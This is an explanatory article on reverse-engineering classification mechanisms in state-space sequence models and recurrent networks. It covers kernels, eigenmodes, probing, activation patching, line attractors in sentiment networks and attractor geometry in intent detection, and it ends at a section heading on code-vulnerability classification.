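# How state-space sequence models classify real data: reverse-engineering their internal mechanisms

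## What is a state-space model, and what would explain its classifications?

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier elements in a fixed-length list of numbers called the state. The elements can be words in a review, samples of a sound recording or voltages from electrodes on a scalp. At each position, the model multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a contribution from the new element. Engineers have described physical systems with equations of this form since Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. SSMs became practical as layers in deep neural networks in the early 2020s and now compete with the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

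A training algorithm adjusts an SSM's parameters, which number from thousands to billions, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and reverse-engineering means recovering it from the trained network. SSMs are good candidates for this because the central step in the simplest kind is linear, meaning that the effects of separate inputs on the state add up, and such a system can be solved exactly. Most of the difficulty lies in the nonlinear steps around it.

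### The linear layer and its kernel

Write u_k for the input at position k, x_k for the state and y_k for the layer's output. The layer computes

x_k = A x_(k−1) + B u_k

y_k = Re(C x_k)

Training sets the matrices A, B and C, which are the same at every position. The state may hold complex numbers, which describe oscillation compactly, and Re keeps only the real part.

Turning this into a classifier takes three more steps. *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each output first passes through a nonlinear function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The model then averages the results over all positions, and a final matrix, the readout, converts the averages into one score per class. The model predicts the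 class with the highest score. With two classes, the difference between the scores is called the output margin. Larger models stack several such layers before averaging.

The recurrence has a second form. Suppose the state is zero before the first input, u_0. Then

x_0 = B u_0

x_1 = A B u_0 + B u_1

x_2 = A² B u_0 + A B u_1 + B u_2

and so on. Multiply by C, and the output at position k (before taking the real part) becomes a weighted sum of the current input and all earlier ones:

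K_0 u_k + K_1 u_(k−1) + … + K_k u_0, with K_t = C A^t B

This operation is a convolution, and the list of weights K_0, K_1, K_2, … is the layer's kernel. The weight on an input depends only on how many steps ago it arrived, not on its value or on the inputs that came after it.

The kernel has an advantage over the state for explaining the layer, because it does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the state. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, point out that replacing A, B and C with V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B and CV, for any invertible matrix V, changes those coordinates but leaves the output the same for every input sequence. The fifth entry of the state, for example, has no meaning of its own, since a different V would put something else there. The eigenvalues of A, like the kernel, stay the same. They are the factors by which A stretches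 or turns the directions it does not mix.

### What a single mode remembers

A diagonal A makes those eigenvalues visible. If its diagonal entries are λ_1, …, λ_N and every other entry is zero, no part of the state affects any other part. Each entry follows its own one-line rule,

x_(k,n) = λ_n x_(k−1,n) + B_n u_k

and the kernel is the sum of N separate pieces, K_t = Σ C_n λ_n^t B_n. Each independent piece is a mode.

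In a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 and with B and C both set to 1, an input of 1 raises the state from 0 to 1. With no further input, the state falls to 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.35 after ten. The time constant, the number of steps the state takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting size, is −1/ln 0.9, or about 9.5 steps. A steady stream of ones drives the state towards 10. An input that alternates between +1 and −1 makes the state settle into swings of about 0.53 either side of zero, because each input nearly cancels what remains of the one before. The mode therefore responds 19 times as strongly to the constant input as to the alternating one. This makes it a low-pass filter, meaning one that responds more to slow variation than to fast.

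A complex eigenvalue also rotates the state. If its size stays at 0.9 but each multiplication turns the state by 45 degrees, a full turn takes eight steps. The real part of the trace is then −0.66 after four steps and +0.43 after eight. Inputs that repeat every eight steps reinforce one another and most others partly cancel, so the mode is band-pass, meaning that it responds most strongly to one range of frequencies.

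Detection in this sense is not enough for classification. Without its nonlinear function, GELU, the classifier above would be linear, and its class scores would be weighted sums of the inputs. Averaging the output of a linear filter over a long recording removes almost any oscillation because the peaks and troughs cancel, so the average would barely change even if a mode resonated strongly with a rhythm in the data. GELU changes peaks and troughs by different amounts, so they no longer cancel fully and the average reflects some of the oscillation's strength. Even an exact account of the modes leaves out this effect.

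### From S4 to S4D to Mamba

Gu, Goel and Ré's Structured State Space sequence model (S4) made SSMs practical on long inputs. Earlier SSMs performed badly when A was chosen at random, so S4 used the HiPPO matrix, which earlier theory had derived so that the state would hold a good compressed record of the input's history. Replacing a random matrix with this one had already raised the accuracy of a predecessor of S4 from 60 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits presented pixel by pixel. Computing the kernel had also required multiplying by A once for every position in the sequence. Making the HiPPO matrix diagonal to avoid this would have involved numbers that grow exponentially with the size of the state. Gu, Goel and Ré instead wrote it as a matrix that can be diagonalized safely plus a simple correction, which greatly reduced the computation needed for the kernel.

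S4 then classified recordings of spoken words, each 16,000 raw audio samples long, into ten words with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The conversion from continuous time to discrete positions involves a step size, Δ, which sets how much time passes between two inputs. According to the equations, the model should still work at a different sampling rate if Δ is changed to match. In an informal test of this, the researchers halved the sampling rate of the test recordings and adjusted Δ without retraining, and accuracy was still 96.3 per cent.

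S4D dropped the correction term and kept a purely diagonal matrix. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for the HiPPO matrix, this reproduces the original kernel as the state grows without limit, and that computing the kernel then takes two lines of code. S4D lost little accuracy. With larger models, S4 reached 91.8 per cent on small photographs flattened into sequences of pixels, and the S4D-Lin variant reached 90.4 per cent. On a 35-word speech task, S4 reached 96.1 per cent and S4D-Lin reached 96.3 per cent.

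In S4D-Lin, the continuous-time eigenvalues are initialized to −1/2 + iπn for n = 0, 1, 2, …. The real part sets the rate of decay and the imaginary part sets the frequency, so the modes start with evenly spaced frequencies. Over one step of size Δ, a mode shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δ/2), which gives it a time constant of 2/Δ steps. The published code draws Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, so the time constants in an untrained layer range from 20 to 2,000 steps.

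An orderly set of frequencies in a trained model may be left over from its initial values. Gu, Gupta and colleagues tested small versions with A and B frozen at those values. On the photographs, accuracy barely changed (85.0 per cent frozen against 85.8 trained), so C and the later steps must have selected the useful modes. On a speech task, freezing lowered accuracy by fourteen points, from 89.6 to 75.6 per cent. Whether the modes of a trained S4D reflect its task or its designer's formula therefore has to be checked case by case.

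Both S4 and S4D apply one kernel to everything. Text is awkward for them, since whether a word deserves remembering depends on the word. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the step size Δ, along with B and C, depend on the current input. They call this selectivity. A itself stays fixed, but the discrete update is exp(ΔA), so a new Δ at every position means a new rate of decay at every position. In the smallest case, with one mode, the update becomes

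x_k = (1 − g_k) x_(k−1) + g_k u_k

where g_k, a number between 0 and 1, is computed from the input at position k. With g_k at 0.1 the old state shrinks by 0.9, as in the worked example. With g_k near 0 the input leaves almost no mark and the state persists. With g_k near 1 the input overwrites the state.

A selective layer has no fixed kernel. How much of a word survives ten positions later depends on the ten words in between, so no single list of weights describes the layer. Gu and Dao tested selectivity on Selective Copying, a synthetic task in which a model must reproduce marked tokens scattered at random among filler. A token is usually a word or piece of a word, but here it is just a symbol. A plain network with S4 layers scored 18.3 per cent, and the same network with selective layers scored 97.0 per cent. On a set of standard language tests, a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged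 63.3 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent for Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

Before the selective recurrence, a Mamba layer applies a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it. This lets information move between neighbouring tokens without entering the state. After the recurrence, a separate branch multiplies the result by a gate. Mamba also uses real numbers by default where S4D uses complex ones, so its modes fade without oscillating. Gu and Dao hypothesize that oscillation helps with continuous signals such as audio but does little for text. Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, simplifies the update further. *From Markov to Laplace*, a 2025 study of how Mamba learns Markov chains, writes this update with a single decay factor between 0 and 1 that varies with the input.

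### Two other ways to carry the past

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the best-known recurrent network from before the transformer. Like a Mamba layer, it updates a state of fixed size and has gates that control how much to keep and how much to write. Gu and Dao's one-mode formula is a classical gate of this family. In an LSTM, the gates depend on the network's previous output as well as the current input, so the state affects its own update, which also passes through squashing functions. In a Mamba layer, the layer's inputs determine every gate, and the update is then linear in the state, so one can unroll it by hand. Because an LSTM can't be unrolled this way, researchers look for special states around which it behaves almost linearly, such as the line attractors found in sentiment classifiers.

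Attention, the central operation of the transformer, stores an entry for every earlier token instead of a summary, and compares the current token with all of them. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that this store grows with the length of the text, while an SSM's state stays the same size. The SSM is faster but loses detail, and the same researchers note that Mamba often does badly at retrieving facts from a long context. Developers have also built hybrids that combine attention with SSM layers, and anyone analyzing these has to account for both kinds of memory.

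Attention produces a table of weights that shows how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. These weights can mislead, but they give the analyst a starting point. An SSM merges the earlier tokens into one vector before using them, so the analyst must work out which tokens still matter.

### Three kinds of evidence

One can compute a layer's eigenvalues and kernel from A, B and C without any data. These show exactly how long the layer could hold an input and which frequencies it could pick out, but not whether the model uses those abilities. A mode has no effect on the classification if it is tuned to a rhythm that never occurs in the data or if later layers discard its output.

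A probe is a small classifier that tests whether information can be recovered from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input (for example, as a positive or negative review), and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe accurately predicts the labels of new inputs, the activations contain that information.

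A probe may be able to read information from a model's state even if the model doesn't use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. In an SSM, the equations show this without an experiment. If a mode's entry in the output matrix C is zero, its state still accumulates the input and a probe can read it, but removing the mode would not change the output.

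Probing results are even easier to misread when the state is linear. Consider a layer with N modes that have distinct eigenvalues and all receive the input. After the first N inputs, the state is those N numbers multiplied by an invertible matrix. In exact arithmetic, a linear probe could recover every one of them, even if the layer is untrained and its eigenvalues are random. Recovering recent inputs from an SSM's state may therefore show only that the state stores past inputs. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should be used to generate hypotheses, and causal experiments to confirm them.

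Interventions supply the causal experiments. The researcher changes an activation while the model runs and measures what happens to the output. Setting an activation to zero (ablation) is the crude form, and it may push the model into a condition it never meets in normal use. Activation patching borrows a natural value instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

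1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every place of interest.

Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift means the chosen activation carries information about the landmark. Activations that encode only what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, will not produce a large shift.

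The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can disagree. If an output needs both component P and component Q, corrupting P alone breaks the output, but restoring P alone does not fix it. If either component is enough, restoring P fixes the output but corrupting P changes nothing, so a researcher who only tried corrupting P would wrongly dismiss it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patched activation carries the effects of everything earlier in the network. In an SSM, this applies along the sequence as well. Patching the state at position 50 shows what the state holds by then, but not which of the previous 49 positions put it there.

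### What counts as an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The second criterion is lenient, since improving performance counts as a practical goal. Mohan and colleagues multiplied selected activations in SSMs by constants and report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, however, their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidate components, and they chose the multipliers by trying a range of values. The gain is evidence that the scaled activations affect performance, but it provides little evidence about what any of them represents or how the model gets from a text to an answer.

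A stricter standard is more useful for classification. An explanation should identify the internal variables the model uses to classify, and describe how each input updates them and how the readout turns them into scores. It should also let us predict what the model will do on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation, and when we alter those variables.

A toy classifier illustrates how an explanation could meet the standard. It has a single mode, with eigenvalue 0.9, and answers "positive" whenever its final state is above zero. The explanation is the update rule plus the threshold, and it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong. An input of +1 followed six steps later by −0.5 should come out positive, because 0.53 of the first input remains. With a gap of seven steps, only 0.48 remains, so the answer should flip. If the state is reset to zero halfway through, the first half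 of the sequence should not affect the answer.

The variables are harder to find in real data. Here, "realistic" data are data collected from the world, with no known rule that generated them. Shikder and colleagues use one synthetic and one realistic dataset. The synthetic dataset contains sine waves of 15 or 20 cycles per second buried in noise, plus a class of pure noise, so we know in advance that frequency separates the classes. The realistic one, SelfRegulationSCP1, consists of recorded brain signals, and nobody wrote the rule that separates its two classes. Mechanisms are easier to isolate on a synthetic task because researchers can check their findings against the right answer. But a model trained on recordings or reviews may not rely on the same mechanism. Researchers have investigated this on realistic tasks including judging the sentiment of reviews, classifying source code and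 brain signals, and predicting the next word of ordinary text. The oldest of this work studied reviews, using recurrent networks that predate S4.

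## How do older recurrent networks classify text?

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a review is positive or negative. A recurrent network does this by reading one token at a time and updating its state, h, with the rule

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t is a list of numbers that represents the current token and F is a nonlinear function whose parameters come from training. After the last token, the readout computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant. The network predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

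The state can have hundreds of entries, and plots of individual entries across a review show no obvious pattern. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) instead analysed the whole state at once, using a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013. The method finds states at which the network comes to rest and treats the network as linear near each one.

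### From a nonlinear network to a set of modes

A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so that F(h*, 0) = h*. To find fixed points, the researchers started from states that the network had visited while reading reviews. An optimizer then adjusted each state to reduce

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of entries in the state. They accepted any state with q below 10⁻⁸, which means that a typical entry changes by less than 0.0001 in one step. These are approximate fixed points, but a state that moves this slowly hardly shifts during a review.

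Zero input stands in for an uninformative word. This is reasonable because the average of all the word vectors was very close to zero, and using the average instead did not change the results.

Near a fixed point, a smooth function is almost linear. If Δh is the state's displacement from h*, then

Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_(t−1) + J_inp x_t

The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, lists how much each entry of the next state changes when each entry of the current state changes slightly. The input Jacobian, J_inp, does the same for the entries of the input. The equation has the form of a linear SSM, with J_rec in place of A and J_inp in place of B, but it holds only near one fixed point, and each fixed point has its own Jacobians.

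The eigenvalues of J_rec give the modes and their time constants, −1/ln|λ| for a mode that decays. To see what a word contributes to each mode, we also need two sets of eigenvectors. A word x that arrived k steps ago has changed the state by

Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

The left eigenvector ℓ_a determines how much of the word's input enters mode a, and the right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which that mode moves the state.

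A two-entry example shows why both are necessary. Suppose at each step the first entry gains half of the second, and the second halves. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the lasting mode has r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) initially changes only the second entry, but the state then moves to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). A push of (1, −1) changes the first entry immediately but decays to zero because its dot product with ℓ is zero. A word's immediate effect on the state can therefore differ completely from its lasting effect.

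### A line of resting states

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update gate RNN, and the "vanilla" RNN. The GRU and update gate RNN are simpler gated networks than the LSTM, and the vanilla RNN has no gates. The team trained each architecture on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

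Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. They recorded its states over 1,000 test reviews and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews spread over many more directions, so the low dimension comes from training and not just from the text.

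The search found about 500 fixed points along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights, so a position on the curve corresponds to a sentiment score. When the researchers started the network from a state it had visited and gave it no input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. In this arrangement, called a line attractor, the state returns to the line if pushed off but can rest anywhere along it.

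The eigenvalues show how long the network can retain a word's contribution. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps 84 per cent of the first word's contribution, while the next two keep 17 per cent. Most of the other modes lose a word's contribution almost immediately.

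To study the effects of words, the researchers drew up lists of positive, negative and neutral words using scores from a separate bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed score and adds the scores up regardless of order. In the LSTM, positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions and neutral words barely moved it. The same was true of the part of the push that enters the slowest mode (the product with ℓ_1), at all the fixed points. The right eigenvector r_1 pointed along the line. In effect, the LSTM keeps a running tally of positive and negative words. A word like "delicious" shifts the state towards the positive end, and the state stays at its new position until another informative word arrives.

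Linearizing the LSTM around the nearest fixed point predicted its next state with an error of around 10 per cent. Over many steps these errors built up, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Linear models can still do the task well, since one that the researchers trained directly was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. The line attractor describes the main thing the LSTM does, but a linearization at one point does not reliably give the same answers as the full network.

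If these networks only tallied words, they should do no better than the bag-of-words classifier. The test accuracies, in per cent, partly bear this out:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

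On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier beat every recurrent network, and on the Treebank the best network was only half a point ahead. But on Yelp the three gated networks beat it by 1.7 to 2.5 points, which adding up individual words cannot explain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected an additional mechanism for phrases such as "not bad". They found similar line attractors in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, although the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

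### How "not" changes the next word

Adding up word scores cannot handle negation, whatever the scores are. The word "not" adds the same amount to "not bad" and "not good", so the first can come out positive and the second negative only if "bad" has a higher score than "good". But then "good" could not be positive and "bad" negative on their own. To handle negation, a classifier has to make the effect of "bad" depend on whether "not" came before it.

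Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, tested whether a GRU trained on Yelp reviews uses context. They first shuffled the words of the test reviews, which preserves the word counts but breaks up the phrases. Accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to near the level of a bag-of-words classifier. Shuffling also creates accidental phrases, such as "not" in front of an unrelated adjective, so some of the fall may come from the GRU applying context to the wrong words.

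They then built a synthetic language with known correct answers. Its ordinary words had scores from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the score of the next word, and another modifier reversed the scores of the next four. A GRU trained to keep the running total again had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while "extremely" pushed it off the line for one step and the other modifier did so for four. While the state was off the line, the same word had a different effect on the total. When the researchers removed the mode that "extremely" excited most strongly, "extremely" no longer affected the next word.

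Nobody has a list of all the modifiers in real reviews, so the researchers searched for them. Starting from a point on the line, they fed the GRU each of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much the input Jacobian changed afterwards. A large change means the GRU will process the next word differently. The search found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "worst". The number words make sense in Yelp reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" mean opposite things.

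After "not" or "extremely", the state left the line and returned over five to ten steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance in the displaced states across all the modifiers. Negating and intensifying words lay on opposite sides of the plane they define. Displacements in the two directions decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Even in the slower direction, only about a tenth of the displacement remains after ten tokens, so "not" affects its own phrase and has little influence on the next sentence.

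A short formula captures most of the mechanism. If h is the state after the modifier and h* is the point on the line, then

J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [m_p · (h − h*)] A_p

Each m_p is a direction off the line, and the bracket measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in that direction. The matrix A_p gives the resulting change in every word's effect. As the state returns to the line, the bracket shrinks to zero and words regain their usual effects. The formula accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers with one term, and 98 per cent with three.

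These observations describe the GRU but don't prove that it uses the plane. To test that, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in the modifier directions at every step and left its position along the line unchanged. The GRU still added up ordinary words but stopped responding to "not" and "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as much as it had under shuffling. Removing the same number of random directions had a negligible effect, so the damage did not come from the removal itself. This is strong evidence that the modifier directions are necessary for processing context.

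The same tools showed that a word's effect depends on its position in the review. The GRU's initial state lay far off the line, where it had much the same effect as the word "extremely", so the first words of a review counted for more. Words near the end also counted for more, because each word's effect on the score starts large and shrinks to a lasting value over about 50 tokens. Both effects were small. Removing the initial emphasis lowered test accuracy by 0.17 per cent, or 68 reviews, and adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review lowered it by 0.05 per cent, or 20 reviews.

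In the most demanding check, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo rebuilt the mechanism outside the network by adding modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier that scored 93.57 per cent on Yelp. Accuracy rose to 94.76 per cent when each modifier multiplied the scores of the words after it, with an effect that decayed. Giving the modified words their own set of adjustments raised it to 95.40 per cent, which suggests that "not" does more than rescale every word by the same factor. Adding adjustments for the beginning and end of the review brought it to 95.63 per cent, compared with 95.84 for the GRU, which recovers about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage. The mechanism is therefore sufficient for most of the gain, but the GRU may not compute each answer in this way, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

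The LSTM and the update gate RNN also responded to modifiers, and a fuller analysis of the LSTM found an arrangement much like the GRU's. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier directions, and shuffling barely affected it. That fits its accuracy on Yelp, which was slightly below the bag-of-words classifier's. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that vanilla RNNs could implement the mechanism but are too hard to train.

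### The labels determine the shape

A line is enough for two classes because one number, the balance of positive over negative evidence, decides between them. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) asked what replaces the line when there are more classes. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and update gate RNNs on news articles, encyclopedia entries, star ratings and comments labelled with emotions.

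A network that sorts text into three classes needs to track only two numbers. The softmax function, which converts the network's scores into probabilities, gives the same result if we add the same amount to every score. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 therefore lead to the same prediction as scores of 6, 4 and 3. Only the differences between scores matter, and N classes have N − 1 independent differences. If the network treats the classes evenly, its states fill a simplex, the simplest shape with N corners. This is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

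Aitken and colleagues first confirmed this on a synthetic language with one evidence word per class and one neutral word. With three classes, two directions held more than 97 per cent of the variance in the network's states, which formed an equilateral triangle. For every number of classes N up to ten, N − 1 directions held more than 95 per cent of the variance.

Real news articles gave similar but less regular results. With three of the four topics in the AG News dataset, the fixed points formed a rough triangle, and each class's readout weights pointed towards one corner. Linearizing around the fixed points gave two modes that lasted about as long as the average article description (35 words), while the other modes decayed much faster. The word "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and most other words hardly moved it. With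 all four topics, the fixed points formed a tetrahedron.

Networks trained to predict star ratings departed from this pattern by using a plane. Five classes would suggest four dimensions, while their order from one star to five might suggest a single line from bad to good. In a GRU trained on five-star Yelp ratings, two directions held more than 98 per cent of the variance, and they roughly corresponded to sentiment and intensity. As a result, "okay" is evidence for three stars instead of an uninformative word, and several uses of "poor" do not add up to one "horrible". Networks trained on a synthetic dataset whose labels depended on sentiment alone matched the real ones poorly, but the match was close when the dataset also included an intensity score.

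Some texts can have several labels at once. Aitken and colleagues studied this case using two labels, admiration and approval, from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments. The network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so the overall amount of evidence for each one matters and the states keep one dimension per label. The states covered a two-dimensional area, which was a clear square with synthetic data. Three synthetic labels gave a cube. The results on real data matched those on synthetic data only after the researchers balanced the examples so that all four combinations of the two labels were equally common.

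The dimension can be estimated without training a network, by counting how often each word appears in each class and finding how many directions are needed to describe the resulting table. For three news topics this gave two dimensions, and for five star ratings two directions explained more than 95 per cent of the variance, as in the networks. Word counts alone do not determine the dimension, though, because a strong penalty on large weights during training reduced it and a weak one could increase it.

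### Intent detection, where the line breaks up

Intent detection assigns a user's request to a category such as "play music" or "get weather". In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) applied fixed-point analysis to this task and found an unexpected arrangement with only a few attractors. Their extension of this work, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), covers two datasets.

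SNIPS is a set of requests to voice assistants, divided about equally among seven intents. The simplex account predicts six dimensions. But with 20 entries in the state, four dimensions were enough to explain 95 per cent of the variance in a GRU and a vanilla RNN, and five were enough in an LSTM. The number of dimensions varied with the type of network and the size of its layers.

The fixed points differed more sharply from the earlier results. Starting from more than 25,000 visited states, the search found three to five stable points in each network and several saddle points. A saddle point attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others, so it can send nearby states to different destinations. There was no continuous line or simplex where the state could rest at any point. The networks also had fewer stable points than intents, so they cannot be settling at a separate resting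 state for each answer.

The network's state at the end of the sentence determines its answer. The final states formed seven compact clusters, one per intent, and the readout weights for each intent pointed close to the centre of its cluster. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.93 and 0.96.

The requests were short, which may explain part of the difference. A network that reads "Play twenties on Groove Shark" needs to keep evidence for only a few steps, so it gains little from states that persist for hundreds of steps. The networks were also much smaller than those of Aitken and colleagues, whose GRUs for real text had states with 256 entries. Nobody has varied request length and network size separately, so the cause is still unknown. Either way, a network can classify text well without a continuous attractor.

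The classes in ATIS, a set of requests for flight information, are very uneven, with almost 74 per cent of examples having the intent "flight". Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues analysed a GRU on 16 intents and reported 93.7 per cent accuracy. Always answering "flight" would score about 71 per cent on the test set they list. Nine dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance, whereas a simplex would need 15. The common intents formed distinct clusters, but many of the rare ones overlapped in one dense region. The GRU never correctly recognized "meal", which had six training examples.

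The researchers considered two reasons the GRU might fail to recognize an intent. Its final states for that intent might not form a distinct cluster, or the readout weights might not point closely enough towards the cluster's centre. Requests for a flight number seem to have failed for the second reason. They formed a fairly distinct cluster, but its centre had a cosine similarity of only 0.57 with the readout weights, and the GRU recognized just a quarter of these requests. Requests about aircraft overlapped with other clusters, but the cosine similarity was 0.91 and the GRU recognized two-thirds of them.

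These diagnoses are correlational and rest on eight test examples for flight numbers and nine for aircraft. A direct test would be to turn the readout weights for flight numbers towards the centre of their cluster. If the explanation is right, recognition should improve without any change to the recurrent part of the network.

### What carries over to state-space models

With zero input, a fixed point x* of a single linear SSM layer must satisfy x* = A x*, or (I − A) x* = 0, where I is the identity matrix. If every mode decays, no eigenvalue of A equals 1, so I − A is invertible and the only fixed point is x* = 0. The layer therefore cannot have a line attractor, which would need a mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

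Stacking such layers does not add resting states. With zero input, the first layer settles to zero and sends a constant output to the second, which then settles to a single state, and so on up the stack. The nonlinear functions between the layers only change where the later layers settle.

In practice, a slow mode can retain evidence much as a line attractor does. The slowest modes in an untrained S4D layer have time constants of about 2,000 steps, and such a mode keeps 92 per cent of a word's contribution over 175 tokens. But if the text goes on without new evidence, the linear layer's state gradually returns to zero, while a state on the LSTM's line attractor stays near its current position.

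Averaging the outputs over all positions, a form of pooling, is another way to accumulate evidence. In a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 and with B and C set to 1, an input of 1 that arrives 50 steps before the end leaves only 0.005 in the final state. But it also adds 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on to the outputs along the way, for a total of nearly 10. The average includes that total, divided by the length of the text. The running sum behind the average is itself a mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, outside the layer. Every input counts about equally except those near the end, which have less time to contribute. An input with ten positions left, including its own, adds 6.5, and the last adds 1. The GRU trained on Yelp instead gave its final words extra weight.

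The GRU's mechanism for negation is harder to carry over to state-space models. In the GRU, "not" moves the state to where the input Jacobian is different. In a linear SSM layer, the input Jacobian is B in every state, so the contributions of "not" and "bad" add. Any interaction between them has to come from the nonlinear steps after the recurrence, for example when a kernel combines neighbouring words and GELU then transforms the sum.

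In the one-mode version of Mamba's selective update, a neutral word that sets the gate g_k to 0.001 leaves the state almost unchanged, whatever its value. Over a run of such words, the mode has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the same as the slowest mode in the LSTM. An informative word can set a larger g_k and move the state. Mamba's short convolution also mixes "not" with "bad" before the layer computes its gates, so the pair can have an effect that neither word has alone. The equations allow both mechanisms, but only experiments can show whether trained models use them.

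## What do learned kernels show about the context a model uses?

A trained S4D layer is easier to inspect than a GRU because its kernel directly shows how far back the layer uses context. If all the large weights are on the last few tokens, the layer combines only neighbouring tokens. If some are hundreds of tokens back, it can connect distant parts of a text.

In 2026, two groups of researchers examined trained kernels in models of source code, focusing on the kernels' frequencies rather than their weights. They took a kernel's preference for slow variation as a sign that the model uses distant context, and a preference for fast variation as a sign that it uses nearby context. Either inference can be wrong, so their conclusions need support from other evidence.

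### From a kernel to its spectrum

To extract a kernel, compute K_t = C A^t B from the trained matrices for every t up to the length of the input. The Fourier transform then converts the kernel into a function of frequency:

K̂(f) = Σ_t K_t e^(−2πift)

The frequency f is in cycles per token and runs from 0, for a constant input, to 0.5, for one that alternates at every token. The layer multiplies the amplitude of a steady wave of frequency f by |K̂(f)|. For the earlier example of a mode with eigenvalue 0.9, this factor is 10 at f = 0 and 0.53 at f = 0.5.

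Researchers summarize a kernel's spectrum, |K̂(f)|, with a few numbers. One is the dominant frequency, where |K̂(f)| is largest. Its inverse is a period, so a dominant frequency of 0.02 cycles per token corresponds to a period of 50 tokens.

Spectral entropy measures how widely the power spreads. Divide each |K̂(f)|² by the total to get shares P(f) that add up to 1, and compute

H = −Σ_f P(f) log P(f)

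This is zero if one frequency has all the power, and log M if M frequencies share it equally.

The spectral centroid is the average frequency, weighted by magnitude:

SC = Σ_f f |K̂(f)| / Σ_f |K̂(f)|

The low-to-high frequency energy ratio (LHFR) is the sum of |K̂(f)| over the lowest 10 per cent of the frequency range, divided by the sum over the highest 40 per cent.

### Finding vulnerable code with one S4D layer

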